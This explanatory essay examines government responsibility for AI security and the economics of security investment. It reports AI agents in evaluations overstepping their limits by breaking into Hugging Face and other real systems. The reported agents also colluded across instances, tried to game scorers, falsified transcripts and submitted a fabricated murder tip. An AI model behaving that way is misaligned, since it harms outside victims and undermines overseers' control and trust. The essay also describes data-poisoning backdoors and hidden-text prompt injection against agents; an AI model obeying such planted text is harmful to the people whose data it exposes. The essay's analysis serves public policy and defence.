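# Government responsibility for the security of AI systems, and the cost of inaction

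## What does securing an AI system involve, and what could a government be responsible for?

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and protecting people from AI systems that fail or are used to cause harm. An AI system here means a trained model and the software, data, tools and computers through which people use it. Researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies argue that governments must secure these systems before a disaster forces them to, and that delay will cost more than action. So far the United States government has mostly relied on the companies' consent. Six chief executives signed an accord on AI with President Trump in September 2026. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes its contents as largely voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

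Whether governments owe their citizens more than that depends on what there is to secure and what role a state would have in securing it.

### The parts of an AI system

Suppose a hospital has given an AI agent (a system that acts with little human direction) the job of reading email from patients and booking their appointments. The agent is built on a model from another company, the developer. The developer collected a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and ran a program that adjusted billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model predicted the text well. Further training taught the model to follow instructions. A software firm then built a product around the model, and the hospital connected the product to its mailbox, calendar and patient records.

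When an email arrives, the software combines the hospital's standing instructions, the email and any records that seem relevant into one long input for the model. The model produces text that includes commands, such as one to create an appointment on Tuesday at ten, and the software carries them out.

An attacker can start with the training data, by putting text on the web in the hope that a developer will collect it. This is called data poisoning. *Securing Intelligence*, an essay by Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites research by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents gave a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen phrase sets off. The number did not grow with the size of the model. Nguyen thinks that this undermines confidence in the integrity of models generally, but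 one experiment is limited support for such a broad conclusion. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish. Still, the experiment is evidence against many researchers' earlier assumption that a poisoner would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would have made bigger models safer.

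The weights are stored on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and anyone who copies them has the model. The theft does the hospital no immediate harm, but the thief can practise on a private copy until he finds a message that fools the hospital's agent. He can also retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. RAND, an American research organisation, grades defences against theft by the attackers they would stop, from amateurs to the most capable states.

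Attacking the agent through its inputs takes far fewer resources, since the attacker only needs to send an email. Suppose a message contains, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the last twenty patient emails to an outside address. A receptionist would not see the order, and would ignore it if she did, but the model receives it in the same stream of text as the hospital's own instructions. Models do not reliably keep the two apart, and exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. Nguyen notes that when OpenAI launched a browser with a built-in agent in October 2025, it acknowledged that it had no solution to the problem.

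The harm the hidden order can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions. An attacker gains very little from an agent that can only read the calendar and suggest a time for a clerk to confirm, but he can get patient records from one that can open them and send mail. Nguyen argues that agents need broad access to be of any use, and that nobody can tell a compromised agent's behaviour from legitimate activity. The second claim seems too strong for a case like this one, where a log would record mail going to an unknown address, although somebody has to keep the log and read it.

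The hospital also inherits the weaknesses of its suppliers. The agent gets into the mailbox with digital keys called tokens. If the software firm stores the tokens of all its customers, an attacker who breaks into the firm can reach every customer's data. A breach of roughly this kind in August 2025 compromised data from more than seven hundred companies, according to Nguyen. He also cites an analysis by the security firm Veracode, which found exploitable flaws in nearly 45 percent of the AI-generated code it examined. If the software firm used AI to write the code that connects the agent to the calendar, the product it sells the hospital may contain similar flaws.

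The agent can also leave patients without appointments when no one has attacked it. It may misread "I can't do Tuesday any more" and cancel the patient's whole course of treatment. Or the hospital may tell it to shorten the waiting list, and it does so by removing people from the list. Engineers call the first an error and the second a case of an agent pursuing its goal beyond its authority.

### Three tasks that get mixed up

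Public debate conflates three jobs that need different people and tools. The first is protecting AI systems from attackers, as when a developer guards its model's weights or a hospital filters the email its AI agent receives. The second is protecting people from AI systems that fail or are misused. The third is protecting ordinary computer systems from attackers who use AI. This third job is part of cybersecurity, an older and larger field, and it belongs to AI security only where a warning or policy connects it to the AI systems themselves.

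Nguyen's essay is about securing AI systems, yet some of its most striking figures concern ordinary cybersecurity, which shows how easily the jobs are confused. He cites Microsoft's finding that 54 percent of recipients clicked on phishing emails that attackers had automated with AI, compared with 12 percent for traditional ones. A hospital defends against phishing with stricter log-in checks and staff training. Neither would stop a hidden instruction to the booking agent, so the phishing figures don't measure how exposed the agent is.

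An Australian exercise had a different gap. As The Strategist reported in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), sixty-four experts assessed five threats: unreliable agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models with public weights, easier access to dangerous capabilities, and a developer losing control of its own model. All five are harms that AI systems might do to others. The exercise did not list theft of weights or poisoning of data as separate threats, although either could lead to several of the five.

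The jobs sometimes overlap in practice as well as in argument. The Australian experts gave first priority to easier access to dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack. A model that helps a novice break into the hospital's network is both an AI system used for harm and a danger to ordinary computers. For the same reason, the United States order of June 2026 on frontier models covers those whose cyber capabilities pass a set threshold.

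### Four roles of the state

A government might be responsible for the hospital's agent as a rule-maker, a buyer and user, a defender against foreign states, or the one that pays after everyone else has failed. Different departments usually do this work, and a government can do one part well and another not at all.

As rule-maker, the state decides what the developer, the software firm and the hospital must do. It could require the developer to test for prompt injection before selling the model, or the software firm to report stolen tokens within days. Existing regulators cover some of this. According to The Strategist's article, Australia has a regulator for AI in medical devices and one for AI in aviation, but none for general-purpose AI. An agent that books appointments but doesn't diagnose patients could easily fall outside the medical-device regulator's remit, and no regulator covers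 the general-purpose model inside it. Rules also have drawbacks. Nguyen reports that pressure from stricter American standards for health data made hospitals and other providers slower to adopt AI in 2025.

If the hospital is public, the state is also a customer and can set requirements without passing a law. It can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no logs, or write into the contract that a clerk must confirm every cancellation. Nguyen wants the United States government to buy AI only from vendors who comply with recognised security standards. The Open Rights Group's *Rights vulnerability* (2026) contains the complaint that British ministers meet the large technology companies but avoid the harder conversation about what the public sector must require before it adopts their systems. The state's purchasing power doesn't extend beyond the public sector, so a private clinic can still buy the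 agent without logs.

A state that buys and runs the agent itself also bears a different kind of responsibility. It is directly responsible if a public hospital's agent leaks records, but if a private clinic's agent does, the question is whether the state should have prevented the leak. The UN human rights office treats avoiding its own failures and preventing those of others as duties of the state. According to CADE's summary of the office's report, *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a state must respect, protect and fulfil human rights when AI is procured or operated as well as when it is designed and sold.

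The state's role as defender begins when a foreign intelligence service wants a model's weights, or a way into every hospital that uses the same agent. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states as the top priority. Gekker and colleagues argue that state attackers exceed what any single company can handle, and that governments should share classified intelligence with developers and help pay for defences that a company could not justify commercially. (Why companies might underinvest even against lesser attackers is a separate argument about market failure.) Several of these researchers work for firms that sell AI security, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge the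 market for it. RAND had the paper reviewed by independent reviewers who knew of the conflict. The point about states seems sound regardless of who profits, since neither a hospital nor a developer can expel diplomats or impose sanctions.

A government can become the payer of last resort without passing a law. Suppose the agent scrambles the appointments of fifty hospitals for a month. Patients will still need treatment, some will have been harmed by the delay, and the software firm, if it is small, will go bankrupt long before it has compensated them. Even a government that had declined every other role would very probably end up paying, much as governments rescued banks in 2008. It therefore has an insurer's interest in the agent's security before anything happens, and like an insurer it needs to know how many hospitals use the agent, which model it runs on, and whether they would all fail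 together.

### Where a duty to protect comes from

The oldest argument is that states exist to provide security. Thomas Hobbes held in *Leviathan* (1651) that people submit to a sovereign in return for protection, and that their obligation ends when the protection does. Adam Smith wanted government to do much less, but in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he still made defence against other societies the sovereign's first duty. This argument best supports the government's role as defender. A foreign intelligence service that sabotages hospitals is close to what Smith had in mind, but an AI agent that loses bookings through poor design is not. One could consistently hold that the state owes people protection against such sabotage but should leave poor design to contracts and courts.

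European human rights law goes further. The European Convention on Human Rights requires a state not only to refrain from killing people unlawfully but also to take some steps to keep others from killing them, which lawyers call a positive obligation. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become fixated on a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father, and the family argued that the police should have acted on earlier signs. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person from someone's criminal acts and failed to take reasonable measures within their powers. The court added that this duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. The family lost its right-to-life claim because the court was not persuaded that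 the police had been in a position to know of such a risk.

*Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) involved a hazard closer to a technological one. Methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993, and the resulting landslide killed 39 people in the slum below. An expert report had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. The court found a violation and held that states must have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private. It also observed that the city could have installed a gas-extraction system without diverting excessive resources.

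Suppose testers show a health ministry how an outsider's email can make the booking agent delete urgent cancer referrals, and the ministry leaves the agent running. This closely resembles the rubbish tip case, because the hazard and its location are known and the remedy is cheap. Loss of control over an AI model is less similar. The Australian experts estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would cause at least moderate harm (more than nine deaths, or more than $20 million in economic cost) within five years. A risk of that size would be intolerable in a rubbish tip. But the Turkish authorities had a report on a particular site, whereas the Australian figure rests on expert judgment about systems that developers have yet to build, so it is much harder to say what a government "ought to have known".

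Some scholars would extend the doctrine to cover this. Grabina (2023) summarises an article in which Jose-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Ramona Vijeyarasa argue that the lack of adequate AI regulation may violate international human rights norms, though this is their argument, not a court ruling. The European doctrine also does not apply everywhere. The United States Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution's due process clause generally gives people no right to state protection from private violence, so an American who wants the government to secure AI must mostly persuade Congress, not a judge.

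### What the Joint Committee said

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses and several parties, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report followed an inquiry that lasted more than a year and received over 70 written submissions. It concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy, and an effective remedy, so much of it concerns systems that work as their buyers intended, such as face recognition in public places, and has little to do with security.

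The committee's account of the law is relevant to security. British law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it, so in the example it applies to the hospital, which did not train the model and cannot inspect it. The committee found that developers are far too free to pass liability on to such users, and wanted those best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. According to Wired-Gov's copy of the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, regulators cannot test an AI system before its release or block a dangerous one, and developers work with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, only voluntarily.

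The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI Bill and a single independent regulator able to order systems off the market. High-risk systems would need approval before use. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the institute, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The most drastic proposal would ban developing very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including AI able "to evade effective human control" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee cited an OpenAI security incident of July 2026 as evidence that AI systems can override their instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

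Not every witness saw so large a gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". In *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubted that one regulator could know enough about every sector from health care to legal services. Ministers promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models. In March 2026 a minister said in answer to a parliamentary question that the country already complied with its human rights obligations (*Digital Technology*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November. The campaign group Privacy International reported in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed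 with no commitments.

### Which measure, and when

Suppose the committee and the court are right, and the state must protect patients from the booking agent. The ministry could switch the agent off, have a clerk confirm each cancellation, make the software firm prove that it has fixed the flaw, require prior approval for all such agents, or pay for testers and publish what they find. Any of these might count as reasonable, and the European court gives states considerable room to choose among them according to their priorities and resources. The options differ enormously in cost and in how many patients they would protect. Comparing them requires evidence about how well each works, which the right to life does not provide.

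It is harder still to say when a government must act. The duty in *Osman* depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known, so a ministry cannot protect itself by declining to look. There is therefore a decent case that a duty to investigate comes earlier than a duty to regulate and takes less to fulfil. People who accept the same duty disagree about how much evidence should then trigger a binding rule. Ludlam and colleagues observe that an AI Act would take time to draft and bring into force, and so could not by itself deal with the immediate risks. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, argued that in a field moving this fast, a policy of wait and see means noticing the growing risks too late (reported by TRT Haber in *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*). The lawyers' observation arguably supports him, because if an Act takes years to produce, a government that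 waits for clear evidence of harm will not have its law until years after that evidence appears.

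## What failures and attacks have already happened?

Most of the public evidence about AI agents breaking into other people's computers comes from a few months in mid-2026. Agents under test at two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into the systems of several companies and an Australian government health portal. Neither developer intended this, so these were failures. There is less evidence of attacks, in which somebody sets out to steal an AI system or turn it on others, and that evidence is harder to check.

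### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its monitoring flagged an intruder in its production systems, and its security team cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The company disclosed the intrusion three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as a system of AI agents that had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were. When it tried to analyse the intruder's 17,000 logged actions with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because the material looked like an attack, so it used a model with public weights instead.

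The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and the test environment closed to the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents got online through a flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used four accounts on other services, according to the updated version of OpenAI's first disclosure (2026). Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many users.

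OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents accessing the internet where they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cyber evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package software. It took the compromised copy offline, made some repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

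OpenAI then found out almost by accident that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's internal network led its investigators to a store of Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). This was nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

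The main outside check on this account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, some after reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had said in July that they wanted the test solutions.

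METR's remit, however, covered only the agents' behaviour and not OpenAI's own investigation and response, so what is known about the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise.

### What the companies found when they went looking

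OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three cases in 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, broke into real organisations while looking for fictional ones, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each time, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

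In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the remaining case, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded the target was real.

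The earliest of these incidents dates from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. Anthropic regards the episodes as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (training meant to make a model behave as its developer intends). That is a fair description of a model wrongly told that everything it meets is simulated, but it fits the most serious case less well, because in all four runs the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

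The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that a wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Anthropic has since signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, so the problem is not limited to private laboratories.

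In August, while reviewing its training records, OpenAI found that one of its agents had entered a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, on 18 June. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed at the delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Eastern Eye, a British minister relayed the Australian government's statement that no personal medical records are known to have been accessed.

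According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the delay occurred because staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI had since begun to monitor training in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. He said this had let the company alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing.

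Anthropic's next disclosures involved much smaller incidents. On 8 October it told American officials that its agents had sent 20 visa applications to the State Department during tests. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Sources disagree about the dates. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, places the applications between May and August 2026, and HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) places one in May and 19 in August of that year. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) places the 19 in August 2025. If the first two are right, most of the applications were sent after Anthropic had started searching for similar incidents. It had cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, but did not do so for all internal evaluations until October.

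PJ Media also reports that on 18 July a Claude model being tested invented a witness sighting and submitted it to a website collecting tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. A spam filter blocked it before any detective saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

*Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article based on the Washington Post's reporting, says that Google and Meta have also reported similar incidents, but it does not give dates or identify victims.

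### Attacks

The best-known misuse of an AI system for espionage became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which got into a small number of its targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though some of the successes it reported were false. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and says it notified affected organisations over the following ten days. It did not name them, and security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

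Some later cases involve less capable attackers. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the United States Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with weak passwords. In a June case, attackers had AI agents test malicious code against security products. Ordinary precautions would have fixed the old weaknesses exploited in the February case, so it is hard to know how much of the damage to attribute to AI. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's claim that it stopped attempts at cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, but blocked attempts leave no victims who could confirm this.

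Most of the evidence about attacks on AI systems themselves comes from researchers. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak internal data, even if no employee clicked on anything. This closely resembles the attack on the hospital's booking agent imagined earlier. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

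The clearest result on data poisoning, the backdoor that took only 250 documents, also comes from a laboratory. A possible case outside the laboratory involves a pro-Russian network of websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of its tests. But some of the chatbots search the web as they answer, so they may have picked up the claims there and not in training. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots similar questions and found far fewer repetitions, mostly on topics where reliable sources were scarce.

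In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses to train its models. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so they could train their own models on its answers. If Anthropic is right, the developers copied some of Claude's capabilities, but neither case involved the theft of model weights.

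Developers also leak their own data without being attacked. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes how Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal files through a misconfigured website in March 2026, then released the source code of its coding product by mistake days later. In May, attackers put malware on Hugging Face under OpenAI's name. *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (CipherWatch, 2026) claims that it reached 244,000 users, but this figure should be treated with caution because many people who see or download a file never run it.

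### How long the victims waited

Each delay in the table runs until the developer told the affected party. The last column shows how much of that delay came after the developer knew.

| Case | Who noticed | Affected party told | Delay since the event | Delay since the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | September 2025 | Unclear | Up to about 10 days |
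| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | Up to about 3 months | 3 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI | 10 September | 84 days | 10 to 40 days |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | 9 days | About a day |
| Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 7 October | 81 days | 9 days |
| US State Department, May and August 2026 | Anthropic | 8 October | 4 to 5 months; 5 to 10 weeks | Unclear |
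| New South Wales, autumn 2026 | OpenAI | Within 48 hours | Unclear | Under 2 days |

Where the delays before and after detection are both known, most of the delay came before the developer detected the incident. If Anthropic had called the Philadelphia police on the day it found the false tip, they would still have waited 72 days. The companies already had the transcripts but had not examined them closely enough. Politicians have mostly complained about slow disclosure, and in the Medicare case they had good reason. The New South Wales case suggests that live monitoring shortens the wait far more than prompt disclosure does, though this is only one case, and the account comes from the company it makes look good.

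Much of this record goes back to a single discovery. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's alert of 19 July would probably have exposed the link to Hugging Face anyway. Still, agents at two of the world's best-funded laboratories had been getting out for weeks before anyone searched for them systematically.

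### How much harm, and how many cases

The harm so far is modest compared with the disasters people fear. No AI system is confirmed to have caused mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, though AI has been blamed for individual deaths. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The agents took credentials, source code and some private data, and used up a good deal of other people's time. Much of the political argument nevertheless rests on the July breaches. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when 26 members of the House of Representatives launched the caucus on 19 November, its founders cited the breaches as the reason Congress needed to understand the risks.

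Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's tally as 44, but that includes agents that faked results or went against their users' wishes, often perhaps without harming anyone outside. An attack by 700 agents and a single false tip can each count as one incident. The incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded the breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models as one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary.

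The count of incidents is probably too low because disclosure has been largely voluntary. A company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report, and will look safer than one that searches 481 million of them. A company that does search can still withhold the total. Anthropic did not publish the number of cases behind its October report, and it withheld the names of the agencies involved to avoid exposing weaknesses in their websites. The transcripts are also imperfect evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, though only on a small scale, and it had to rely on AI agents that it calls often unreliable for much of the reading. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. Other investigators who depend on a company's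 invitation will feel the same pressure.

The count can also be too high, or at least make things look worse than they are. Anthropic said its October cases had minimal real-world impact, while the White House's AI task force called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. It isn't obvious whether a tally should include twenty unprocessed forms. Developers also have some interest in making incidents sound dramatic. OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face breach called it "unprecedented" and said it had involved state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, a description that also served as advertising. Some attacks blamed on AI would have happened anyway with older tools.

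These distortions are worst for small incidents. A regional power cut or a billion-dollar fraud would have victims who noticed, even if they took months to trace the cause to an AI system. The absence of such cases is therefore better evidence than any count of minor ones. Stolen weights are an important exception, because the owner still has the original model and may never find out that it was copied.

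## Why might companies not secure AI well enough on their own?

OpenAI kept its cyber evaluations running in the summer of 2026, and Hugging Face had to clean up after them. Economists call a cost like Hugging Face's an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those whose decision causes it. The economic case for government action on AI security is that if companies ignore other people's losses, they will spend less on security than society as a whole would want. AI developers can reasonably reply that they already have strong reasons to protect what they build, and that contracts, insurance, liability law and the fear of bad publicity make them pay for part of the damage they do to others.

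### Who pays for a breach

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

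He also cites the economist Hal Varian's point about an attack in 2000, in which hijacked computers flooded large websites with traffic. People might gladly pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but they would hardly pay $1 to stop somebody using that computer to attack Amazon. An AI developer deciding how much to spend on keeping its test agents off the internet is in much the same position. The White House Council of Economic Advisers accepted the argument for cybersecurity in general, writing in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead companies to underinvest even when they behave rationally.

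The cash machine example also partly supports the developers' position. Nobody had to tell American banks which locks to buy, because the rule on who paid for fraud was enough. A contract between a hospital and the company that sells it an AI booking agent could similarly set who pays when something goes wrong. But contracts can also push costs onto whoever has less bargaining power, and the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers were far too free to do that to their customers. The hospital's patients also have no contract with the developer.

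### How much a firm will spend

Companies underspend on security more when they bear less of the loss from a security failure. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the standard model for deciding how much to spend.

Suppose a developer faces a 40 percent chance of a breach if it spends nothing more on security. Call this chance v, so v = 0.4. A breach would cost the developer L = $100 million. Spending z million dollars reduces the chance to

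S(z) = v / (αz + 1),

where α measures how much protection a million dollars buys. With α = 0.1, the first $10 million halves the chance of a breach to 20 percent, and halving it again takes another $20 million.

The developer wants to minimize the sum of its security spending and expected loss, z + S(z)L. It should keep spending until one more dollar of security reduces expected loss by one dollar, which happens when αz + 1 equals the square root of vαL. Here vαL is 4, so αz + 1 is 2, and the developer spends $10 million and accepts a 20 percent risk.

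Now suppose the breach would also cost other people $800 million. Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to such cases in 2015. For society, L is $900 million, the square root is 6, and the best level of spending is $50 million, which leaves a risk of 6.7 percent. Raising spending to that level cuts the total expected cost from $190 million ($10 million of spending and $180 million of expected loss) to $110 million. The extra $40 million of spending prevents $120 million of expected loss, but only about $13 million of that would have fallen on the developer, so its shareholders would be about $27 million worse off.

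Reducing the risk to zero would not be worthwhile for society, because each dollar spent beyond $50 million buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for the kinds of curve they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security, though other researchers have since found curves for which this limit doesn't hold.

The developer's behaviour can also improve without it bearing the whole loss. Suppose contracts and lawsuits raise its share from $100 million to $400 million. It then spends $30 million on security, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the total cost is $120 million, $10 million above the lowest possible. I think this is the best argument for relying on private incentives, because making the company pay for less than half of the damage achieves seven-eighths of the available gain.

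These results rest on strong assumptions. The firm knows v, α and L. It cares only about averages, so it treats a small chance of ruin the same as a certain loss of equal expected size. It decides once, and the attacker does not respond by trying harder or going elsewhere. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where both men taught, described the model as at least partially confirmed by tests in several settings. A survey, *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, found that companies invest more when they treat cybersecurity as part of their internal controls over financial reporting. American law requires listed companies to maintain such controls, so this apparently private motive is partly a result of regulation.

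### When the attacker is a state

The value of α depends on the attacker. A million dollars spent on log-in checks will stop many amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe an employee or use a software flaw that nobody else knows about. Suppose α is 0.01 instead of 0.1, with everything else as in the first example. The first $10 million now cuts the risk only from 40 percent to about 36 percent. That saves the developer less than $4 million, so it spends nothing. Society would still be best served if the developer spent about $90 million, which would lower the total expected cost from $360 million to $279 million.

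Gordon and Loeb used a differently shaped curve and similarly found that a firm may do better to concentrate on protecting moderately vulnerable information, because its most vulnerable information can cost too much to defend.

There is also a statistical reason why defenders get so little for their money. Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about ten thousand, or one in a hundred, and so has very probably missed the one the attacker found. (Anderson's text says the defender finds one flaw in ten, but his inputs give one in a hundred, which strengthens his point.) One way out is to make the part that must be secure small enough to check completely. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted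 included a version of this, a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold a model's weights, among their ten most important priorities.

A company might have no commercial reason to prevent some attacks. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives the example of a foreign state planting a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which would not change the developer's profits in peacetime. The developer may also not know enough to worry, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, governments have classified intelligence about threats that developers cannot see. A developer's estimate of v may therefore be badly wrong.

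I can't find a good private solution to this problem. A defence ministry that buys AI can pay for stronger protection as part of the price, but then the government is already intervening as a customer.

### When one company's security depends on another's

A developer's security also depends on other organisations' defences, because intruders often get in through them. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model took a security company's credentials and used them to get further in. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked how this shared risk affects the incentive to invest in security.

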